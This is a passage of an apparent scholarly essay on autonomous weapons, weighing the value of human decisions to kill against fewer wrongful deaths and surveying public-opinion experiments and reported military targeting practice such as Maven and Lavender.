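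Heller complains that objections which ignore consequences would forbid autonomous weapons even if human soldiers killed more civilians than the weapons did. He quotes Daniele Amoroso and colleagues, who say that human dignity is a reason to forbid the weapons and that no improvement in performance could override it. The jurist Robin Geiss suggests that a human decision to kill may get whatever moral substance it has partly from its irrationality. Heller thinks most people would side with Duncan MacIntosh, who, if forced to choose, would pick a good robot that would kill only the deserving over a bad human who would kill someone undeserving.

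MacIntosh makes the choice too easy, because the human in his case is wicked and the robot never errs. In the brigade case, the officers are decent people and the drones kill 30 people who should have lived. But the flaw in MacIntosh's case doesn't help anyone who believes in a veto, since a veto would require choosing even the wicked human over the robot.

The brigade can't justify keeping the officers by saying that we are more responsible for what we do than for what we fail to prevent. Defenders of absolute rules often use this principle to explain why a doctor may not kill one patient to save five with his organs, even though more people die if she refuses. But the brigade does all the killing in both cases, and it wrongly kills 50 people instead of 30 if it keeps the officers.

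Heller's complaint therefore seems right about the veto, but it doesn't apply to the other two views. He lists Leveringhaus among the uncompromising critics, but Leveringhaus accepts that a large enough gain would outweigh his objection. It also isn't strange to let people die for something other than a better outcome. Many countries won't take organs from the dead without some form of consent, and patients die waiting for kidneys as a result. People can think this rule is right and still admit that they would change it if enough patients died.

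Heller also thinks the law may forbid an army to accept any extra civilian deaths for the sake of human authorship. The law of war requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and in his view a state that could reduce civilian deaths by using an autonomous weapon would have to use it. Heyns accepted that such an obligation could exist, despite his worries about dignity. But Lieblich takes "constant care" to require human discretion until the last moment, so the phrase hardly settles the matter. If Heller is right, the duty binds at least those armies that already have the drones. A government might avoid it by not buying any, but that would not help the 20 people.

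### The people who pay

The patients who die waiting for kidneys belong to the society that made the rule, and the rule protects their bodies too. The 20 additional people killed in the brigade's district would mostly be foreign farmers, who would die for the sake of a good that belongs to the citizens who sent the brigade. This is the most serious objection to accepting even a moderate threshold, and it applies particularly to the public version of authorship.

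A country that really valued human authorship could offer to risk its own soldiers' lives for it. Its officers might cut their mistakes from 50 to 30 if patrols went close enough to see people's faces, but 15 soldiers would die on those patrols. Human decisions would then kill no more farmers than the drones would, and the extra deaths would be among the soldiers of the country that wanted humans to decide. If the public would let 20 farmers die for the sake of authorship but not 15 of its own soldiers, it probably places too little value on the farmers' lives.

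The objection is weaker when the people at risk are citizens, as with a city's police. But even then, most wrongful deaths might happen in two or three poor neighbourhoods, while most votes for keeping human officers come from elsewhere.

If instead the person killed has a claim to human authorship of the decision, as Heyns and Asaro believe, the farmers bear the added risk of human error for their own benefit rather than someone else's. It then makes sense to ask whether they would accept that risk to have a human decide.

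### A fair share of the risk

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, argue that the fair distribution of risk matters more than whether someone is responsible for every death. They are responding to Sparrow's responsibility gap argument, and they accept his assumption that a larger total benefit can't by itself justify wronging someone.

Simpson and Müller begin with the example of a bridge, which engineers must build to a required standard of reliability, called its *tolerance level*. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge, people may die without anyone being to blame, because a stronger bridge would have taken money from better uses. With some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product meets the standard. If a traveller hallucinates after taking the malaria drug mefloquine, we need to know how many other people took it and what happened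 to them.

Simpson and Müller would regulate armed robots in the same way. Public authorities would decide how reliably a robot must avoid attacking the wrong people, engineers would have to meet that standard, and commanders could use the robot only in the conditions it was approved for. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the deaths that followed. Some wrongful deaths might still be nobody's fault, and Simpson and Müller think that is acceptable if the risk was fair.

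One objection is that people who use a bridge benefit from it, whereas armed robots protect one country's soldiers by shifting danger to another country's civilians. Simpson and Müller compare this to *The Wind in the Willows*, imagining a world where only Toads drive and everyone else has to dodge the cars. They answer that war with robots should be compared with war fought by soldiers alone, not with peace. A dam that might collapse exposes the villagers below it to a new danger, but they are better off if they are less likely to drown in a collapse than they were in the floods the dam prevents. Similarly, civilians gain from the robots if *r2*, their risk of wrongful death from a force that includes robots, is lower than *r1*, their risk from an all-human force.

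But fewer deaths don't always justify a policy. Simpson and Müller take an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, which reduces expected deaths to 20. Another reduces them to 11 but raises the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000. Many people, including Simpson and Müller, think the second policy is wrong because it puts that million in greater danger for the sake of the others. But they think armed robots are more like a policy that removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest. Everyone benefits, though unequally, and it would be perverse to refuse to make anyone safer unless we could make everyone equally safe.

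The drones' lower total, 30 deaths rather than 50, doesn't show that they pass this test, because they wouldn't necessarily kill 30 of the same 50 people. They might spare 40 of the people the brigade's officers would have killed and kill 20 whom the officers would have spared. If 10,000 farmers live in the district and mistakes are random, each farmer's risk falls from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 333. But suppose 500 of the farmers are shepherds, and the drones make all their mistakes by taking a shepherd's crook for a rifle. Each shepherd's risk then rises from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 17, although fewer people die overall. By Simpson and Müller's standard, the army shouldn't use those drones, at least around shepherds. Officers' mistakes may also cluster, on young men for instance, so an inspector would need to compare who dies under each method as well as how many.

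### What the farmers would choose

If the farmers had to choose beforehand, without knowing which of them an officer or a drone would mistake for a fighter, nearly all would presumably choose the drones, though a shepherd who knew about the crooks would not.

Some farmers might prefer the officers even at a higher risk. Simpson and Müller point out that some shoppers would rather pay more for a product than pay less and have part of the price go in tax, and that people might feel similarly about the risk of being killed. Being hunted by a machine could awaken something like an old fear of predators. They expect this aversion to fade as robots become familiar, just as people got used to self-checkout tills. That comparison is weak evidence, because tills don't threaten people's lives. Still, a farmer would need a very strong aversion to accept two-thirds more risk, especially for her children.

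A sensible farmer would also ask how many attacks there will be. The example fixes the number at 1,000, but an army that can select targets faster may attack more of them. According to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, the United States had never in its modern history carried out precision strikes at the rate it reached in Iran, and its wide use of AI seems to have made this possible. An expert told Fortune (2026) that carrying out the strikes in that way would have been almost impossible without AI. At three wrongful deaths per 100 attacks, the drones would wrongly kill as many people in about 1,667 attacks as the officers would in 1,000. In 2,000 attacks, the drones would wrongly kill 60. The farmers might still accept that if it ended the war sooner, but they couldn't decide from the error rates alone.

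So the farmers would probably choose the drones if the number of attacks stayed the same and no group did much worse. If human authorship is owed to the person killed, this largely settles the question. A patient may give up her right to a second opinion when waiting for one is dangerous, and a farmer could likewise give up a claim to human judgement that made her more likely to die. A defender of dignity could say that nobody can waive this claim, but then it looks more like a rule that other people impose on the farmer than a right of hers.

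The farmers prefer the drones, but that doesn't mean they accept the attacks. Their first choice would be for the brigade to go home. Enemy fighters might choose differently, because they have more to hope for from an officer's mercy. The citizens who send the brigade never agreed to give up their own interest in authorship. They may still regret losing it, but they can't reasonably ask the farmers to face more danger to preserve it.

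### Fewer deaths or better redress

The families of the dead may also want somebody to answer for what happened. Eggert asks how we should choose between more harm, where courts can punish the wrongdoers and victims can get compensation, and less harm with nobody to hold accountable. She thinks putting wrongs right has value in itself, so the possibility of redress could favor the officers if both methods caused the same harm. But she thinks it would be fetishistic to prefer more deaths so that someone can make amends for them, since redress matters because people's rights matter. In her view, any workable theory has to give the most weight to preventing the wrongs. She doesn't say exactly how much weight redress should have, and thinks it may vary from case to case.

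In the brigade's case, redress seems to matter little. A state can compensate a family without finding a culprit, and Eggert also suggests that having benefited from the drones may be reason enough for it to do so. The families of the drones' 30 victims would not see anyone punished, but neither would most families of the officers' 50 victims, because an honest mistake usually isn't a war crime. If three of the 50 deaths led to a conviction, keeping the officers for the sake of redress would mean accepting 20 more deaths to get those convictions.

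### A machine that can only block

Simpson and Müller's second condition is that the risk to civilians must be as low as is technologically feasible, not just lower than the risk from soldiers. The drones might not meet this condition. If another arrangement would wrongly kill only 10 people, 30 wrongful deaths would be too many.

The brigade might get the same result by keeping its officers and giving the machine only the power to stop their strikes. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a weapon of this kind. People choose the target, and software in the weapon checks for protected symbols, protected sites and signs of surrender. If it finds one that the planners didn't expect, it aborts the strike. They call this "MinAI" and contrast it with systems that would have to work out everything a soldier may ethically do, including what counts as proportionate.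 They think MinAI is far easier to build and that armies have a moral duty to develop it.

Humans make many mistakes that a machine could catch. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz et al., 2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which civilians were killed or injured in operations by forces that reviewed their strikes for legality. In some cases, commanders had knowingly accepted the harm, but in the vast majority someone had missed signs that civilians were present or mistaken civilians for fighters. In 2015, American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan even though it was on their no-strike list.

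If the machine catches 80 per cent of the officers' wrongful selections, ten of the 50 people die, 20 fewer than the drones would kill by themselves. A person has still judged every killing that goes ahead. Nobody has judged that the other 40 should live, but few people would insist on a human decision before an army spares someone.

This result depends on several assumptions. Each of them can fail to some extent before the arrangement becomes no better than the drones alone, at 30 deaths:

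- The machine has to notice what the officers missed. If it is fooled by the same smoke and the same bad camera angle, it will catch fewer of their mistakes. At a catch rate of 40 per cent, 30 people die.
- The officers have to stay careful. If they relax because the machine will catch their mistakes, and their wrongful selections triple to 150, 30 people die even though the machine still catches 80 per cent.
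- Blocks have to hold. If officers override half of the correct ones, 20 of the 40 people die after all, which again makes 30.
- The mistakes the machine misses must be no deadlier than the ones it catches. If one of them is a strike on a full hospital, the arithmetic is useless.

A catch rate of 80 per cent is also more than simple MinAI could achieve. Software that recognises red crosses might have saved the hospital, but it wouldn't save a farmer whom an officer has mistaken for a fighter. To do that, the machine would have to tell farmers from fighters about as well as the brigade's drones do. Even a red cross can be hard to detect. Devitt and colleagues point out that a pilot using an infrared sensor may not be able to make out a coloured marking, and software using the same sensor would have the same trouble. It would need a different sensor, or at least an up-to-date map of hospitals.

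The machine may also wrongly block attacks on lawful targets. Of the officers' 1,000 selections, 950 are lawful, and if the machine blocks one in 20 of those, about 48 enemy fighters escape. Some of them will later kill soldiers or civilians, so the net number of lives saved is lower than 40. The enemy could deliberately cause more of these errors by painting red crosses on its trucks. Galliott and Scholz answer that this is already a war crime, and that false markings would be easy to check with the Red Cross. They also describe an experiment in which researchers altered stop signs so that an image classifier mistook them for speed-limit signs. A different kind of system, which first locates objects in a scene, recognised the signs correctly every time. This result is reassuring about one kind of deception, but an enemy who already hides among farmers will probably try others.

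The arrangement also gives up most of the machine's speed. If an officer spends one minute on each target, approving 1,000 attacks takes almost 17 hours. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* reports that the US Air Force hopes AI will eventually let American forces hit 1,000 targets an hour. Seventeen officers could keep up with that pace if they worked without breaks and never spent more than a minute on a target. If each target needed ten minutes, the brigade would need 167 officers. With fewer, they would have to hurry, which may turn approval into a formality.

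Breaking Defense reported that in an Air Force exercise called DASH-2, AI tools produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the AI's plans wouldn't have worked, and the comparison should include the time someone would need to find those before anyone flew them.

Someone who cares about public authorship might object that software is overruling an official who acts for the citizens. If it wrongly blocks a strike and the gunner who escapes kills two of the brigade's soldiers, nobody decided to risk letting that particular gunner escape. But the citizens can decide in advance to accept some missed targets in return for fewer wrongful deaths, just as they accept that some criminals go free because courts require strong proof. They can more easily adopt that rule as their own than one that lets a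 machine decide who dies.

### When nobody has time to approve

The combined arrangement works only if a person has time to decide. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may act faster than a commander can intervene, or where communications have failed. A warship's crew may have about a minute between detecting a low-flying missile and being hit by it, and several missiles may come at once. Navies have long used automatic guns such as the Phalanx to shoot down such missiles.

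A ship's automatic gun is the usual example of a case where human approval is impossible, but it is easy for defenders of human authorship to answer because the gun normally destroys missiles with nobody in them. Even if it fires at a crewed aircraft, the captain who switched it on may have already decided that anything approaching the ship at that speed and on that course in a war zone is an attack. But nobody would have decided to shoot at an airliner in trouble that came in on the same course, so the captain would need good reason to think that none was near.

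A harder case is a rocket crew firing at a town from behind some farms. Drones overhead could find the launcher and hit it ten seconds after the first rocket. An officer would need two minutes to check the video, and by then the crew would have fired everything and driven off. Suppose this happens 100 times, and drones that strike without waiting for approval would save 60 people in the town but wrongly kill five near the launch sites. If an officer must approve each strike, the five live but the 60 die. A machine that can only block strikes would not help, because the delay comes from the officer's approval.

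If human authorship is only a tie-breaker, the brigade should obviously use the drones. It probably should under most thresholds too, since requiring human approval leads to 55 more deaths over 100 attacks, or more than one for every two decisions. That is a far higher rate than the 20 deaths in 1,000 attacks.

The veto is easier to defend here than in the main case because the rocket crew, not the brigade, kills the 60 people in the town. A defender can argue that preventing those deaths doesn't entitle the brigade to kill in a way that is wrong in itself. This position is respectable but hard to hold if the brigade is there to protect the people in the town. If they are citizens of the brigade's own country, for example, the people who die for the sake of human authorship are the same people it is supposed to benefit.

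The officer can recover some authorship by narrowing the instruction. If she tells the drones to hit only vehicles that have just launched a rocket, she has judged in advance that anyone operating such a vehicle may be attacked, and the software has little left to decide about the crew. It still has to judge whether too many bystanders are near the launcher, and the five wrongful deaths come from that judgment. She could forbid strikes within 50 metres of a house and accept that some launchers will get away, but she still couldn't look at each launch and decide whether to strike.

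### Trials that don't resemble the battlefield

All these comparisons assume that the brigade knows the drones will wrongly kill 30 people. In reality, that number would be an estimate from trials, and the district might differ from the trial site.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental target-recognition program that did well under ideal conditions. When the angle of the sensor and the target changed, the program was right only about a quarter of the time, but its estimate of its own accuracy stayed near 90 per cent. Newer systems are much better at recognising objects, but the experiment still shows why such an estimate is a poor substitute for checking a program's results.

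*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that no weapon has a single level of reliability. A rifle that works perfectly in a laboratory may jam in a desert, and a trained marine who keeps the sand out will have fewer problems with it than a beginner. Some missiles home in on the strongest radio signal and can't distinguish military radar from a civilian transmitter. They are reliable where every strong signal is military, but predictably hit the wrong thing elsewhere. So the drones' figure of 30 would apply only to a particular kind of district and crew, and perhaps season, since snow or thick leaves can interfere with sensors.

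Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the district differs from the trials in a way that matters, and that the drones would then wrongly kill 90 people instead of 30. The expected number of deaths is 50, the same as with the officers. Someone who holds the tie-breaker view would now choose the officers, and someone with a threshold of ten would keep them until the drones' expected advantage exceeded ten lives. Authorship can therefore determine the choice when the gap is uncertain, even if it counts for very little against a known gap of 20 deaths.

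The officers may also do worse in an unfamiliar district, but they differ from one another, so some of them will probably notice that something is wrong. If every drone runs the same software, they may all make the same mistake at once.

Starting small would limit the damage but wouldn't quickly show which method is better. In 50 attacks, the officers would wrongly kill two or three people on average and the drones one or two, and chance could easily reverse that. By the usual statistical standards, a good chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 5 per cent and 3 per cent would require roughly 1,500 attacks by each method. Someone would also have to find out who the dead were, in a district where fighting may be continuing. By then the enemy would have changed its habits, which might change how accurate the drones are.

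This kind of uncertainty does less harm when the machine can only block. If its catch rate in the district turns out to be 25 per cent instead of 80, about 38 people die, compared with 50 if the officers had worked alone. A mistaken block prevents an attack on a lawful target, but it doesn't select a farmer. The danger is that the officers will come to trust the machine. If they let their own wrongful selections rise from 50 to 67 because they expected the 80 per cent catch rate from the trials, a 25 per cent rate would leave about 50 people dead, as many as without the machine.

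## Survey experiments on what people object to

Philosophers ask whether anything would be lost if drones made fewer mistakes than a human officer. Psychologists and political scientists have put much the same question to thousands of people. If people stop objecting to machine killing once they hear that the machine is more accurate, they were probably worried about mistakes, but if they still object, they may value a human decision for itself.

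People who oppose autonomous weapons may fear mistakes, worry that no one will be held to account, or object to machines making lethal decisions at all. A low error rate should reassure the first group, and a promise to hold an officer accountable should reassure the second. Neither should reassure the third. A poll that only asks whether people approve can't separate these objections, but an experiment can, by giving randomly chosen groups different information and comparing their answers.

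### Early polls and what they mixed together

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. She reported in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* that 55 per cent opposed them, and that nearly 40 per cent of all respondents were strongly opposed. Most military personnel in the survey were also opposed, according to Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), though a sample of this size can't include many of them.

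Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019) reports a larger poll, which asked 18,795 people about weapons that would select and attack targets "without human intervention". Across the 26 countries, 61 per cent were opposed and 22 per cent were in favour. Majorities were also opposed in some less wealthy countries, including Peru (65 per cent) and South Africa (59 per cent). India was an exception, with 50 per cent in favour and 37 per cent against.

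When Ipsos later asked opponents for their reasons, 66 per cent said the weapons would cross a moral line, 53 per cent that they would be unaccountable, and 42 per cent that they would malfunction (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka 2023, *Algorithmic Aversion?*). People who gave the first reason might object to machine decisions as such, or they might object because they think the weapons will kill children. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, therefore separate how morally convinced people are from whether they care about the weapon's inherent nature or its results. In two American surveys, they found that moral conviction was common, but that some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians.

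Michael Horowitz had argued that simple polls mix people's views on autonomy with their views on weapons in general. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) reported his experiment, in which opposition to autonomous weapons weakened substantially when the scenario gave them a military advantage over the alternatives. Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva that Horowitz had led people to think only about usefulness by mentioning neither unwanted side effects nor moral concerns. She thought he had measured when people will set their moral concerns aside. Horowitz defended the experiment in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016).

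Carpenter's complaint seems fair, but a poll with no context has the opposite fault, because people fill in the context for themselves. Military usefulness is also different from accuracy. An American poll cited in *Adopting AI* (2023) found that support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30 to 45 per cent if adversaries were developing it. That suggests some people will tolerate such weapons out of fear, but the poll did not measure whether they would trust one to distinguish civilians from combatants.

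### Decisions that turn out well

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, told participants how the decision turned out. The participants, recruited online in the United States and Canada, read about an American drone over Baghdad that detects a man who looks like a known terrorist in a crowded suburb. Either a Colonel Jones or a computer called CompNet decides to fire. The missile misses the terrorist and kills four children on their way to school. On a permissibility scale from 1 to 5, the 237 people in the analysis gave an average rating of 2.97 to the colonel making the decision and 1.69 to CompNet making it, a gap of more than one standard deviation.

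The wording was loaded because it described the colonel as having a great capacity for compassion and CompNet as totally lacking it. Bigman and Gray reran the study without those phrases, and the gap shrank only slightly. In a further study with 459 people, half read instead that the missile killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders. The good outcome raised ratings by about 0.7 points on average, but having the colonel decide instead of CompNet raised them by about 1.6.

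So people disliked the machine's decision even when it went well. They may still have worried about error, because a good outcome can come from a bad method. Someone who hears that a drunk driver got home safely can still think he shouldn't have driven, and a participant could likewise think CompNet was lucky not to hit the school.

Bigman and Gray came closer to testing accuracy with a medical case. Somebody must decide whether to operate on a boy who will probably be paralysed without the operation but has a 5 per cent risk of dying from it. When the doctor and the computer both had a 75 per cent success rate, only 7 per cent of participants wanted the computer to decide. When the computer's rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's was still 75, 72 per cent wanted the computer. The other 28 per cent accepted 20 more bad decisions in every 100 to keep the doctor, ten times the rate at which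 the brigade's officers cause additional deaths in the earlier example.

The result depended on participants seeing both options together. When Bigman and Gray showed about 400 other people only the doctor or only the computer, the higher success rate made no significant difference to how permissible they found the decision. The opening case compares two options, so the side-by-side version resembles it more closely. But a citizen who reads that a drone has killed someone usually sees only one option. This difference in presentation may be why aversion looks firmer in some studies than in others.

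### A pilot who makes more mistakes

In a June 2022 survey experiment, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone whose human pilot chooses what to hit or one whose software chooses. Either drone might kill civilians mistaken for insurgents.

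One group learned nothing more, and only 7 per cent of them preferred the autonomous drone. Other groups read that, according to data from previous operations, the two drones were equally likely to misidentify civilians, or that the piloted drone was somewhat or much more likely to. Rosendorf and colleagues report the changes as odds ratios, where the odds are the number of people choosing the autonomous drone divided by the number choosing the piloted one:

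| What people read about the risk | Change in odds from the row above | Approximate share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | × 2.0 | 13% |
| Somewhat higher with a pilot | × 10.2 | 61% |
| Much higher with a pilot | × 1.2 (not significant) | 66% |

Only the 7 per cent is a reported figure. The other shares follow from multiplying the odds.

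Nearly everybody wanted a human to decide when the risk was equal, but the majority switched when the autonomous weapon was modestly safer. Many Americans therefore seem to treat a human decision as a tie-breaker, or as worth a small number of additional deaths at most. On the threshold view, more people should also switch as the gap in risk widens. There was little sign of this, although groups of about 200 are too small to rule out a moderate rise. Roughly a third still chose the pilot when the pilot was much more dangerous to civilians.

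Some of this third probably believe in a veto. But the experiment made everyone choose one of the drones, including people who first answered "neither", so some may have opposed the strike and picked the more familiar weapon.

### Whether people believe the numbers

Others in that third may not have believed that the software was safer. Rosendorf and colleagues asked another 300 Americans to estimate the risks. On average, they put the chance of misidentifying a target at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. One sentence in a survey may not change the mind of someone who starts with that view. The researchers checked whether participants could recall the percentage they had read, but people can remember a number and still think it is wrong.

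Disbelief of this kind would make the objection to machine decisions look stronger than it is. Another bias works in the other direction. If two options differ in a single number, people may guess that the question is about that number and answer accordingly, much as Carpenter complained about Horowitz's scenarios. They might give the number less weight after a month of public argument about the weapons.

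The survey of 300 avoids part of this problem because it used people's own estimates of the risks. Those who thought the autonomous drone less error-prone were more likely to choose it, but those who thought the risks about equal still tended to prefer the pilot. This is probably the best evidence in these studies that something besides error matters to people, though it might not be whether a human makes the decision. In a third survey, people also preferred the drone they thought more likely to accomplish the mission, and someone who considers two drones equally safe for civilians could still expect the pilot to do a better job.

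### An officer to hold accountable

The same experiment tested whether holding someone accountable would change people's choices. One group read that the risks were equal and that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. They were no more likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who had read only about equal risk. When people in the group with no extra information explained their choice, only 8 out of 216 mentioned responsibility.

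In the third survey, which had 1,037 participants, 57 per cent did think it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but that belief didn't predict which drone they preferred. The test was weak, though, because the promise covered the strike in general and didn't explain how a court could fairly convict an officer for a choice the software had made. Sparrow's responsibility gap is about that difficulty, and nothing participants were told would have resolved it for those who had thought of it.

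People are also quite willing to blame the machine. A University of Essex study led by the psychologist Rael Dawtry, described in *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024), found that people held robots more responsible for the same deaths if they were described as more advanced. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle and colleagues asked people whether an AI, an autonomous drone or a human pilot should launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk a child's life. Among those willing to judge the machines morally, more than 80 per cent favoured launching, whichever agent was involved, but they assigned blame differently to humans and machines. Even if, as a philosopher may argue, it makes no sense to blame a drone, people who do so may worry less than philosophers do that nobody will be to blame.

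### Dignity and "human hands"

The objection to a machine making the decision, whatever the outcome, is the hardest to measure. A month after the main experiment, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 836 of the participants whether even terrorists should be treated with dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automatic execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. People who agreed more strongly were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. The association was not statistically significant among those who had read that the pilot was more dangerous.

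The score is an imperfect measure of dignity, because agreeing that only humans should kill humans is almost the same as stating a preference for the pilot. When the third survey asked about dignity directly, 71 per cent saw no difference between the drones, yet 41 per cent thought that being killed by the computer program was less ethical. One participant in the main experiment wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". Others wanted someone who could feel compassion or decide not to fire. These remarks are closer to Leveringhaus's view than to Heyns's, although the participants who mentioned compassion may have meant that it would save civilians.

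Bigman and Gray explain the aversion differently. Their participants thought machines much less able than humans to think, and especially to feel, and in statistical models this perceived lack of mind accounted for much of the aversion. This resembles the philosophers' argument that machines can't understand what killing means. To test their explanation, Bigman and Gray gave the medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its own emotions, but people found it hardly more permissible for the computer to decide. They also barely believed that it had emotions, rating its capacity for feeling at 1.95 out of 5, so the result doesn't show how people would judge a machine they believed could feel.

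None of these experiments isolates public authorship. The pilot and the colonel are human and also serve the state, so people could prefer them for either reason. A better design would keep the error rate fixed and add a third option, a human pilot employed by a private company. Anyone who cares mainly about who acts in the citizens' name should dislike the contractor nearly as much as the software. If people accept the contractor and reject the software, Dorfman and Harel's theory doesn't describe what bothers them.

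### Outside the United States

Most of the experiments have asked Americans about scenarios with terrorists, whom people may be more willing to see killed by any method. Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann addressed both limits in a 2026 study covering the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk of misidentification had a similar effect in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese participants were more supportive overall.

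*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey in which 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and Taiwan, rated the appropriateness of various military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The lowest-rated use in every country was a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. This reaction is much milder than the one Ipsos found. The difference may be partly because the new question described a defence system, which sounds less alarming than a weapon that searches for people. Attitudes may also have changed between the surveys.

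Jungherr and colleagues measured principled opposition separately, with statements such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who agreed were less favourable to the autonomous system, but a general belief that AI benefits society predicted respondents' views of the system about four times as strongly. The survey also gave no information about the system's accuracy. Someone can sincerely agree with "never" and drop the principle on learning how many deaths following it would cause, so agreement doesn't show that the principle overrides other considerations.

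### How much better the machine must be

A direct test is to offer people better and better machines and record when, if ever, they accept one. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered such a survey in May 2026 for about 1,500 Americans. Participants first choose between human decision-making and an AI system that performs equally well, and are then offered improvements of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Those who still refuse are offered improvements of up to 100 per cent. Someone who switches at 1 per cent treats human decision-making as little more than a tie-breaker, while someone who switches at 20 per cent gives it more weight but will give it up for a large enough improvement. A "never-switcher" seems to require a human decision however well the machine performs. On this scale, the drones in the brigade's district, which cut wrongful deaths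 from 50 to 30, would be a 40 per cent improvement.

The design also compares fully autonomous weapons with AI weapons that a human authorises or can override. If as many people refuse the supervised weapons, they object to AI in war rather than to the missing human decision. To discourage careless answers, the researchers plan to let participants adjust a real $100 donation to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Adjusting it reduces their own bonus if the researchers select their choice. Participants could still doubt the stated improvements, and the donation would not show whether they did.

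### From a common intuition to a true one

If a reliable study found that 30 per cent of people would never accept autonomous weapons, a government could learn a good deal from it about what voters will tolerate, and it might matter to lawyers who appeal to the public conscience. It wouldn't show whether the 30 per cent are right. Many people once thought it dishonourable to refuse a duel, and a careful survey would have shown how common that belief was without showing that it was correct.

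Surveys can weaken an argument from intuition. A philosopher who says everyone can feel that machine killing is wrong is relying on a reaction that, in many people, accompanies the belief that machines make more mistakes. If the reaction goes away when the belief does, it isn't evidence that human authorship is valuable in itself. Reactions that persist without the belief are better evidence, but they also need a supporting argument.

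Survey results are especially relevant to Sparrow's view, because he thinks respect for an enemy depends partly on convention, so what most people find disrespectful bears on what is disrespectful. The American experiment is a problem for him because it suggests that the convention rules out an autonomous drone that is only as good as a pilot, but perhaps not one that spares more civilians.

The Americans who chose between the drones were also in no danger from either, and Jungherr and colleagues left out countries at war, including Ukraine. If the person killed is owed a human decision, the opinions of people who live where the drones would fly matter most, and they might weigh an additional risk to their children differently.

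## Observed practice: when human approval is a real decision

When the two drones were equally risky, most people surveyed wanted a human to choose the target. Armed forces that use AI to find targets generally reply that a human already does. For anyone who values human authorship, whether that reply is adequate depends on what the human does before approving a target, and outsiders know little about this. The evidence is a few official inquiries, some figures that armed forces and their suppliers choose to publicise, and a lot of anonymous testimony.

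### How long anyone looks

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon initiative to bring AI to soldiers. Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how it works. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target in live satellite or drone video. The user picks one, compares the weapons that could reach it, and orders the strike in the same program. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

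Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that Maven users could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. In May 2026 the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, told GZERO Media (2026) that the whole system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 a day afterwards. The later figure averages one every 17 seconds around the clock, though many people share the work, and processing a target isn't the same as approving a strike on it. Manson thinks people's ability to check the results is quietly eroding. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision.

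Speed alone doesn't show that anyone is careless. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that before Maven his people spent about 3 per cent of their time analysing data and 97 per cent assembling it. If software assembles the data, an officer could study a target for longer and still finish sooner. CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour.

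But armed forces seem to have used much of the saved time to cut staff and strike more targets. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS estimates was ten times what was possible before. The people reviewing Maven's suggestions also had many mistakes to correct, at least at first. Tech Brew reports that in American military tests as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 84 per cent for human analysts. CSIS says Maven's performance has improved dramatically since then.

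The best-known figure for time per target comes from Gaza. *Lavender*, Abraham's (2024) investigation for the magazine +972, described an Israeli system that marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. According to Fortune (2024), the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and its list of potential targets reportedly reached 37,000 people. Intelligence officers said they knew the system was only about 90 per cent accurate. One officer, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024), said he spent 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and checked that the target was a man. He thought he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers are all anonymous, and Fortune said it couldn't verify their accounts.

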